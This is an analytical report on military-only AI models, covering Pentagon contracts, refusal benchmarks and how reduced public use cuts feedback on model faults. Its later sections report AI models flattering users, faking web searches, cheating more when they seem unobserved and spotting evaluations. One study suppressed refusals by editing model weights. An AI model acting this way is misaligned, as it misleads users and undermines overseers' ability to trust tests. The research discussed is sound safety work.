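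The Pentagon seems to have more control over Google's filters than over OpenAI's. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* adds that the Google contract advises against using the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. If Google used a filter to enforce that clause, the Pentagon could ask Google to relax the filter.

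A usage policy doesn't change a model's software, so one has to read the contract to find it, because testing the model's answers can't reveal it. Semafor quoted the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy as requiring models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. A company could meet that requirement by deleting the restrictions from its contract, and its model might still refuse requests as often as before.

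Where a model runs doesn't change the answers a given set of weights produces, but an outdated version on an isolated network can look like a customized one. Outsiders can often learn which cloud an agency uses from authorizations and announcements. The model version is harder to find out, as the launch of ChatGPT Mil showed.

These changes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose the public version of a model declines to explain how a type of roadside bomb works and an Army version explains it. The developer may have retrained the model, told it that its users are bomb disposal staff, or removed a filter. To find out which, an investigator would run both sets of weights without instructions or filters. If they still behaved differently, further training would be the likely cause. Only someone who holds the weights, or has the developer's cooperation, can run this test.

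### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Gov

Government customers could already use two ordinary Claude 3 models through Amazon before Anthropic announced Claude Gov, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. A person familiar with the Claude Gov models told the outlet that the models could work in top secret environments. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the military had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, three months before the announcement, under the usage restrictions that later led to the dispute with the Pentagon.

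Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists four improvements. The models refuse less when handling classified information, understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects important to national security, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysis.

Only the change in refusals loosens a restriction. It makes sense for a public model to refuse to work on a document marked secret, because the user may have no right to have it. On a classified network, nearly every document has such a marking, so an assistant that refused them would be useless. The other three changes improve the model's skills, and a hospital or a bank could ask for similar ones in its own field. Anthropic didn't explain how it made any of the changes or which public model it started from.

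The company also wrote that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". The announcement does not list the tests or include their results. Anthropic publishes much more about its public models. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, issued about two weeks before the Claude Gov announcement, describes a wide range of pre-release safety tests. The company later corrected some figures in it and disclosed what it changed. Its *Transparency Hub* summarizes key safety results for models as recent as Claude Sonnet 5.5.

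The statement about testing may well be true, but it is hard to interpret without the results, because two models can take the same test and get different scores. Tests written for public models may also leave out situations where Claude Gov was meant to behave differently, such as a request to summarize a secret report on a foreign weapons program. If a test counts refusals as safe, a model built to refuse less could score worse for doing what its customers need.

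Anthropic has since acknowledged that some of its models follow different principles. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Claude should behave, was written for Anthropic's "mainline, general-access" models and says that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" it. The passage doesn't name those models, though Claude Gov is an obvious candidate. In *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, Nossel describes a second Claude "available to do just about anything the Pentagon says". Anthropic disclosed much less than that, and it lost its Pentagon business because it refused to allow two uses. But those limits were in a usage policy, so Nossel could still be right that the model itself would have complied with a prohibited request.

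Even less information is available about the newer products. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* calls ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government "custom variants" but gives no test results, and the phrase could mean only that they are hosted separately. By contrast, EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models, has published refusal rates for three of its own models and figures on how much performance one of them lost when its refusals were reduced.

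### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

In September 2026, The Intercept published part of a contract document labeled P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. It includes a request for a custom version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

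OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft proposed by the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the clause, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the two sides agreed to such language.

The government's handling of the records makes this harder to check. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that P00003 was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released records and the actual contract. The government had not released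 a corrected contract when the article appeared.

By both sides' accounts, the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, since OpenAI itself attributes the wording to the Pentagon. It is still unclear whether the version signed on February 6 contained the clause. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because drafts of an amendment often have the same number as the final text, and the signed page might refer to a P00003 without the disputed words. But a government lawyer's confirmation, even though it was withdrawn, is a good reason to want to see the signed text.

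The clause's meaning is also unclear because the government blacked out most of the document. "Minimal" could mean that the model should stop refusing ordinary military questions, or that it should refuse almost nothing. Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross the company's red lines, which would conflict with the second reading.

Only test results from the model the military uses would show how it behaves. Even the signed contract would not settle this, because OpenAI could have reduced refusals without being required to, or supplied its ordinary model and changed only the instructions.

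### How often models refuse military questions

Soldiers and analysts have good reasons to ask about things a public assistant is trained to avoid. A bomb disposal officer needs to know how a device works, and an analyst studying a terrorist group has to read the group's instructions for attacks. A refusal wastes their time, and in an emergency it could leave them without information they were counting on.

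The most direct measurements come from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models serve soldiers badly. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They were told to choose realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, an AI model judged whether the reply was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance.

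| Model | Answered | Evaded | Refused | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 33.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 54.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 0.3% | 96.7% | 0% |
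| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 2.1% | 33.8% | 0% |

The public models in the table now have successors, which may behave differently. Results still vary widely between developers, and they also depend on settings. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions with its reasoning mode off and 83.3% with it on. The blank replies probably came from filters, which the researchers think a developer could remove fairly easily for a military customer.

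The veterans picked questions that were likely to cause trouble, so GPT-5.2's 95% refusal rate doesn't apply to a soldier's questions in general. If one in 50 of an analyst's questions were of this kind, a model that refused 95% of those would refuse about 2% of all the analyst's questions. An "answered" question also didn't necessarily get a correct or useful answer, because the scoring program counted any reply that contained none of the telltale phrases. Outsiders can't judge how reasonable the questions were, because the company keeps this set private. The company also tested the models on 1,500 AI-written variations. Every model refused these less often, though the ranking was very similar.

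In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than 1.7% of them. The researchers had removed violent content and asked what the rules require, not how to carry out an attack. DeepSeek R1's results show how much the questions matter. It answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model, but in this test it was among the models that refused some questions, doing so in nine of the twelve subject areas.

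Johns and colleagues found few refusals, but these tended to come on questions where an answer mattered, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B seemed to react to words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Wrong answers were much more common than refusals and harder to notice, since an officer who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, so even the best models got about one question in 20 wrong.

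### What happens to a model's other safeguards

A model can refuse less on one subject without being less safe in general. Suppose a public model refuses 60% of questions about explosives and 98% of requests to write a blackmail letter. If the defense version refuses 5% of the explosives questions and still refuses 98% of the blackmail requests, the developer has removed only refusals that its users needed removed. If the refusal rate for blackmail also falls, to 70%, the developer has weakened a safeguard that those users had not asked it to change.

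FitzGerald and colleagues want to remove only the behavior that stops soldiers from carrying out a mission and keep many other safeguards. Their results suggest that this is difficult. Military training by itself barely changed the refusal rate. EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, while gpt-oss-20b, the public OpenAI model it came from, refused 97.0%. EdgeRunner Medium refused far fewer, but the researchers gave no figure for the public Mistral model it came from, which may have refused just as few.

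The researchers then directly edited EdgeRunner 20B's weights to suppress refusals, producing versions that ranged from nearly unchanged to heavily altered. TruthfulQA, in the last column, is a public test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

| Veterans' questions answered | Non-military test requests refused | Change in military task scores | Change in TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
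| 3.3% | 95% | −0.3% | +1.0% |
| 69.5% | 57% | −2.0% | −13.0% |
| 79.6% | 49% | −4.8% | −13.9% |
| 88.2% | 40% | −7.1% | −15.8% |
| 93.1% | 10% | −14.3% | −17.3% |

The non-military requests guided the editing, so the model refused fewer of them, as expected. It also refused fewer military questions, although the editing didn't use them. Refusals on different subjects evidently depend partly on the same features of the model, so this method can't produce a model that helps with explosives and is as strict as before about everything else.

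The editing also made the model less competent, at some tasks more than others. The version that answered 93.1% of the veterans' questions scored 28% lower on a test of military personnel work but only 4% lower on one of cybersecurity. When the researchers read the new mistakes, they found that the reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often, which a user would have trouble noticing. Scores fell much less in the version that answered 69.5% of the questions, and for some tasks a commander might reasonably accept a 2% loss to get so many more answers.

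Editing weights is cruder than further training, so these results are weak evidence about what Anthropic or OpenAI would produce. A developer can train a model to answer questions about explosives while also training it on many examples of refusing blackmail. Both companies also work with much larger models than EdgeRunner 20B, which has about 20 billion weights. FitzGerald and colleagues regard editing as a stopgap and recommend building military models without the unwanted safety training from the start.

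Further training can have side effects. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security holes that the user wasn't told about. The resulting model answered about 20% of a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code in ways the researchers judged misaligned, such as calling for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When the researchers changed the tasks so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared.

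That last result is mildly encouraging for defense models, because most military training data would presumably present a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose, like the version with the security class. The risk would be greater if a developer trained a model to comply with harmful-looking requests without context that explained them. But coding exercises are very different from intelligence reports, and the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a model like Claude Gov. The standard safety tests that Anthropic says it ran on Claude Gov cover many subjects where military training shouldn't need to change the model's behavior. If Claude Gov's scores on those subjects matched the public model's, that would be good evidence that the company had made only a narrow change.

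## What feedback is lost when the public does not use a model

A developer's safety tests cover only the faults that somebody expected. Users of a public model find many of the others, often by accident. The developer loses much of this feedback if only government staff use the model, and may lose nearly all of it if they use the model only on classified networks.

### How people find faults in a public model

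A rare fault has to occur before anyone can notice it, so more conversations make it more likely to be found. Variety also helps, because teenagers, tax lawyers and people writing in Tagalog all put a model in situations its designers didn't plan for. Some of them complain when it goes wrong, and journalists report the complaints that seem serious or strange. Outside researchers look for faults so they can publish them, and some developers run bug bounties, which pay people who report a flaw privately. The developer can also study the conversations, as far as its privacy rules allow.

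Much of this disappears when the public can't use the model.

| Channel | Government users only, unclassified | Classified users only |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of use | Much smaller | Very small |
| Variety of users and tasks | Mostly office work | Narrow, but includes tasks the public never does |
| Users' complaints | Survive if the agency passes them on | Survive inside the agency, but the developer may never see the details |
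| Outside researchers | Lost unless someone invites them | Lost, except for researchers with clearances |
| Journalists | Depend on leaks and public records | Depend mostly on leaks |
| Bug bounties | Possible with vetted participants | Possible only with cleared participants |
| Developer's study of conversations | Depends on the contract | Lost unless cleared staff do it on site |

Restricting a model to government use reduces complaints less than other kinds of feedback, but people complain only about faults they notice. An official may not notice one invented sentence in a convincing summary. An outside researcher might look for such errors, but can't test a model that runs only on government machines. Journalists also have limited access. The Intercept had to sue to see the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers, and contracts reveal little about how a model behaves.

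A government edition loses little feedback, because the public uses the same model and usually gets it first. Government-first access delays public feedback. If an agency has a model for 30 days and trusted partners then have it for six weeks, the developer waits more than ten weeks for the first public reports, and the agency uses the model without them until then.

Defense-only access can remove public feedback permanently, though feedback on a closely related public model can partly replace it. A fault that the public finds in Anthropic's Fable 5 is probably in Mythos 5 too, although the public can't find faults that appear only in answers to requests that Fable's safeguards block. Faults in Claude Gov are harder to find this way. If Anthropic trained it further, any faults introduced by that training may not exist in a public model.

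### How long a rare fault can stay hidden

The table shows a hypothetical fault that occurs in one of every 10 million conversations and that users report in 1% of cases. All the numbers are invented, although 3 million is about the number of people GenAI.mil is meant to serve. The last column assumes that a program scans every conversation and detects half the cases.

| Users | Conversations a week | How often the fault occurs | Average wait for a user's report | Average wait with a monitoring program |
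|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 billion | 100 times a week | 1 week | About 3 hours |
| 3 million government staff, ten conversations each | 30 million | 3 times a week | 33 weeks | About 5 days |
| Staff on a classified network | 200,000 | Once in 50 weeks | 96 years | About 2 years |

The first report of this fault from the classified network would take 96 years, and the agency will have replaced the model many times by then. Even the 3 million staff may not report it in time. If the Pentagon installed a new model every four months, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one report before the model was replaced. Ten conversations a week is also a generous assumption. If GenAI.mil's users sent 50 million prompts in its first five months and each prompt were a separate conversation, the first report would take about eight years.

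A fault also does less harm when fewer people use the model. The public would encounter this one 100 times a week, while staff on the classified network would encounter it about once a year. If each case wastes an hour of someone's time, the missing report hardly matters. But if the fault puts a false detail into an assessment used for targeting, one case could kill people. Over a year, there is about a 65% chance that the fault occurs at least once on the classified network and about a 1% chance that anyone reports it. Losing feedback is therefore most serious for work where a single mistake can do great harm, which includes a lot of classified work.

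These figures assume that the fault is equally likely in every conversation, which isn't true of many faults. Suppose a model goes wrong only when it reads a particular kind of intelligence report, and then only once in every 10,000 times. If 10% of the conversations on the classified network involve such reports, the fault will occur there twice a week, and somebody will report it after about 50 weeks. If perhaps one public conversation in a million resembles this work, the public would encounter the fault once in ten weeks and report it after about 19 years, so general release would be nearly useless for finding a fault of this kind.

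Automatic monitoring helps in any deployment, but it can't find a fault that hasn't occurred yet. Even with a perfect monitoring program, the first case on the classified network would take 50 weeks on average to appear. False alarms are easier to handle there. If the program wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, staff on the classified network have 20 to read each week, which one cleared employee could manage, while the public service would produce 100,000. The greater difficulty is that somebody has to specify which faults the program should detect, whereas a user who complains may be describing one that nobody has thought of.

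### GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reported that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

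The update generally did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and users' feedback had made clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Several journalists who wanted to cover the story had already contacted Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI.

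OpenAI could have found this fault before the public did. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and the testers' doubts were a good clue. A specific test, which the company later promised to add, would probably have caught it. But the testers were overruled, and within days public use showed that they were right. OpenAI also learned from public use how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which its tests were not designed to detect.

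The same update would have been much harder to catch on an isolated network. Intelligence analysts might have enjoyed praise for their assessments as much as the users in the A/B test did, and people rarely complain about being praised. A weak assessment might have gone up the chain of command because the model had called it excellent. OpenAI also couldn't have changed the instructions on a Sunday night, because it can't reach such a network.

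Grok's antisemitic posts of July 8, 2025, were even more visible because they appeared publicly on the social network X. xAI later blamed an update to the software around the model that had been active for about 16 hours. In a private government assistant, each user would have seen only the replies to their own prompts, so the pattern would have taken longer to notice.

A government edition with different instructions might have escaped the fault, but that difference also limits what public use can reveal about it. Nobody outside government tests the military chatbot's instructions, although thousands of people may test the public chatbot's every hour.

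Feedback protects a government user only if someone in government is prepared to act on it. The public had given a clear warning, but the Pentagon still announced xAI's contract six days after the posts. It had probably settled most of the terms by then.

### Forecasts from real conversations

Developers can now get some of this evidence before a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a method that OpenAI has tried on its GPT-5 models. The researchers take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then counts how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about using a tool.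 After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check whether the predicted rates were right.

The forecasts were best when a new model behaved very differently from the old one. When a misbehavior's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13. The method would also have uncovered a new fault in GPT-5.1 before its release. That model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search.

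The same fault produced the worst forecast for a later model, GPT-5.4. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They blame differences between their simulation and the actual product, which they think engineers can mostly fix. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the method did no better than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The method is useful as an early warning, but OpenAI still needs real conversations to find out when its forecasts are wrong.

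Simulations can also miss very rare faults. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing it.

Government users are poorly represented in this kind of study. The researchers excluded conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that federal agencies use, and traffic from software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. They also excluded conversations with attached files, which are common in office work. So even when the public and an agency use the same model, a fault that appears mainly in the agency's work could be missing from the forecast.

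A developer could still use the method on a model it never plans to release. Anthropic, for instance, could give Claude Gov a million ordinary conversations from its public service, if its privacy rules allowed it, and compare the replies with the public model's. This comparison would be a good way to find side effects of military training, because there is no obvious reason for the two models to answer questions about tax or poetry differently. It would reveal much less about how Claude Gov handles a secret intelligence report. Williams and colleagues warn that their forecasts apply only to conversations like the ones in the sample, and a developer that never sees the classified conversations cannot check its forecast afterwards.

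The method also needs a steady supply of recent public conversations, which a company that sold only to defense agencies wouldn't have. The company or the Pentagon's own testers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues tried this, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to spot large problems, but WildChat will become less useful as people find new uses for AI.

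A few users can sometimes reveal a serious fault. OpenAI had to stop using one new model internally after it misbehaved during long tasks. The company turned the failures into tests, and found that improving on those tests made its models safer in real use. A single long task can involve hundreds of actions, so a model has many more chances to go wrong than in a short chat. Counting conversations therefore underestimates what an agency could learn from a few thousand staff who use a model for long assignments.

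### Models that recognize a test

Tests are weaker evidence if a model behaves differently during them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It recognized at least 98.9% of the records from each set of standard tests, and mistook 5.4% of the real conversations for tests. It usually recognized tests by their format, such as a question that looked like one from an exam.

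Newer models more often raise the possibility in their reasoning that they are being evaluated. In one test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

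A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. The evidence on whether behavior changes is recent and mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added an opening line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the older Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

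In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and judged that in 43% of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

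*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, contrary to what one might assume. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false description made its results substantially worse. So some models may fail a test because they have misread its purpose, which would make them look more dangerous than they are.

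These results disagree on the direction of the error, but in each case a developer would need records of real use to discover it. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap only because OpenAI had such records. The developer of a defense-only model on a classified network has little besides its tests, and it can't tell whether they make the model look better or worse than it is.

The problem already affects Mythos Preview, which the government used before the public had anything comparable. AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found that it never did so spontaneously, but couldn't rule out that it behaved differently because it recognized the evaluation. The NSA might have been able to answer that from its own use of the model, but it has published nothing about how the model behaved.

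### The Clipper chip

Governments have tried before to replace public scrutiny with private review. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. To reassure people, the government let five outside experts examine it. Their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning et al., 1993) explains that they also looked at other parts of the system, because the security of a call depended on all of them.

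The flaw that became famous was in how the chips checked a block of data sent with each call, not in the cipher. The block contained the call's key in a form that only the government could unlock, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block looked valid. The chip checked this with a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the call's details. Because a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, a user could try fake blocks until the chip accepted one, and then have a call protected by the NSA's own cipher that the government could not unlock.

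In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) describes finding this in 1994 as a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA had given him sample cards with a related chip and agreed that he could publish whatever he learned. He sent the agency his draft, somebody passed a copy to the New York Times, and the story appeared at the top of the front page.

The government replied in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that its researchers had known a determined user could defeat the feature and had accepted the risk. The statement also quotes Blaze's draft to point out that the trick took 28 minutes, too long for a phone call, and didn't expose anyone's conversations. This may all be true, but the government explained it publicly only after an outsider had found the flaw, and people deciding whether to support the chip would have wanted to know earlier. Even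 when private reviewers find a fault, others may not learn about it.

Blaze's account of Clipper doesn't quite support the claim that only open release finds flaws, though Clipper is sometimes cited as evidence for it. AT&T sold a telephone device with the chip inside, and Blaze had two, but they were much less useful to him than the NSA's cards. He needed something he could experiment on and permission to publish. A developer or an agency could offer researchers the same terms for a restricted model. Blaze also thinks the chip would have failed without his discovery, because it was expensive and the store of keys was such an attractive target.

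Every Clipper chip had the same weakness, so one person with one card could demonstrate it. But a model can have a fault that occurs only once in 10 million conversations, and even a very good researcher working alone for a year would probably miss it. Outside experts can replace some of the scrutiny that a restricted model loses, but they can't replace the volume of use.

Outsiders can find things quickly once they have access. The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues published their first findings the next day, after several hours of analysis, in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*.

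### When public feedback misleads or costs too much

The public helped cause the GPT-4o fault as well as expose it. Among other changes, the update rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks this reward weakened the main one that had kept flattery under control. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A developer learns more from a written complaint, which a person can read and judge, than from millions of ratings fed straight into training. Government users could cause the same problem if, for instance, a developer trained a model on senior officers' ratings of its briefings.

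Public feedback can also pull a model away from what defense users need. When a chatbot explains how a bomb works, the public and the press complain, which gives the developer a reason to make the model refuse such questions. Hardly anyone outside the military is likely to complain when the model won't help a bomb disposal officer. The veterans who wrote test questions for EdgeRunner AI found refusals that developers had not fixed despite years of public use. Some of those refusals were probably a response to public pressure.

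The most serious objection is that releasing a dangerous model can do irreversible harm. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update took OpenAI about a day and ended most of the harm, though not for anyone who had already acted on bad advice. Withdrawing a hacking model would achieve much less. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026 and withdrawn it four days later, attackers would have kept every vulnerability they had found. Developers cannot withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded.

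Even in less extreme cases, when a developer learns about a fault from public use, the fault has already affected people who never agreed to be testers. In the invented example, about 100 people encounter the fault in the week before the public reports it. That is acceptable if the model sometimes formats a table badly, but terrible if it encourages somebody to starve themselves.

A developer can avoid much of this choice by releasing a public version with stronger safeguards. By releasing Fable, Anthropic gets reports from users on the underlying model's general behavior, and loses them mainly in areas such as advanced hacking, where public experiments would be most dangerous. This approach doesn't help with a model trained differently for defense customers. It also doesn't justify keeping an ordinary office assistant from the public, since the developer would lose the feedback and prevent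 very little harm.

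## Whether classified use can supply its own feedback

Analysts on a classified network notice some of a model's mistakes, and the network can log every question and answer. This evidence could replace much of the feedback the public would otherwise provide. But someone with a clearance has to collect it and tell the developer enough to fix the problem, and the agency then has to install the corrected model. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's Claude Gov, the developer sees almost none of this evidence.

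### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic maintains that, after deployment, it can't reach Claude or see how the military uses it. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company also can't operate or read the classifiers, probes (tools that examine a model's internal activity) or other systems that monitor a running model.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that nothing in the record contradicted Anthropic's account, though the Pentagon, which was trying to show that the company was a threat, had a strong motive to dispute it. In a March memo, Emil Michael had warned of "backdoors" and of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. To correct a fault in the model itself, Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it completely.

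Anthropic can't see the risk scores that Claude Gov records, so it is unclear who reads them. Even someone who read them carefully would learn more about misuse than about the model's mistakes, because a harmless prompt can still get a wrong answer.

The Pentagon can send Anthropic comments and requests. But Anthropic told the California court that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, its government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. The company meant this as proof that it was a good supplier, but it raises doubts about how well the feedback works, since every large language model makes mistakes. Either the customers didn't notice Claude's mistakes, or they didn't report them, or Anthropic was summarizing general praise and leaving out routine complaints.

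Reports of refusals probably reach the developer more often than reports of other faults because users can't overlook a refusal. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic also heard about the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though these involved its ordinary commercial model.

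The most serious mistakes could stay hidden from the developer. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. The Wall Street Journal had reported that US Central Command used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. There is no public evidence that Claude contributed to that strike. If it had, Anthropic could have found out only from the military, a contractor or the press.

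The court filings cover models that Anthropic supplied through its partners' platforms, and the company could learn more about how its models are used under other arrangements. For example, the Anthropic engineers reportedly working at the NSA may see much more of how that agency uses Mythos.

### OpenAI's staff and the redacted oversight section

OpenAI claims to have more insight into its classified deployment than Anthropic had. It says running the model only in the cloud will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects OpenAI's red lines.

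| | Claude Gov, according to Anthropic | OpenAI's model, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Partners' platforms | Cloud only |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic can't see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Company's view of prompts | None | No details |
| Company staff | Respond to the Pentagon's comments and requests | Cleared engineers and safety researchers |
| Changes after deployment | A new model replaces the old one after government testing | OpenAI updates the classifiers, with no details on approval |

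OpenAI's safety researchers are to be "in the loop" and help improve its systems over time. That could mean reading conversations every day or getting a summary every few months. OpenAI also doesn't say whether they may share what they learn with colleagues who lack clearance. Those colleagues probably include most of the people who train its models.

The contract amendment of February 27 describes a more practical job for OpenAI's engineers, who work on site helping government employees set up and use the system. An engineer sitting beside an analyst can notice what a classifier would miss. If the model keeps confusing two villages with similar names, the analyst might just retype the question until the answer looks right. The engineer would see this and could change the model's instructions that day.

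Engineers can watch only a small share of the work, though. If 20 of them each observe 50 conversations a week on a network that handles 200,000, they see 0.5% of the total. They would come across a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 about once a week, but a fault that affects one in a million about once every 19 years. Their job is also to get people using the system, so they may solve a problem on the spot without writing it up for anyone else.

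An engineer who does write up a fault can't send the secret document that caused it to the training team. The engineer could instead invent an unclassified document that causes the same fault. For the two villages the model confused, that might be a made-up report on two farms with similar names. The training team could then work on the fault without learning which villages the analyst was studying. This takes effort, and it fails when the fault depends on secret details.

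The amendment has a "System Oversight" section that might explain how much of this OpenAI can do, but the government blacked it out. The section could give OpenAI access to logs, or set out how the Pentagon supervises OpenAI. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about xAI and Google. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

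### NSPM-11's rule on modifying a system

A developer that learns about a fault may still need permission to fix it. In NSPM-11, the White House requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The White House's fact sheet describes a slightly different rule. It leaves out the word "materially", so even a tiny change would need approval. It also implies that a company could disable a system with prior approval, whereas in the memorandum approval seems to apply only to modifications.

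The memorandum doesn't define "material change." Replacing a model is clearly one, but adding a phrase to a filter might not be. A cautious developer would probably ask before adding the phrase, because it could otherwise lose its contracts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls this potential loss of contracts the "backstop" for the rule.

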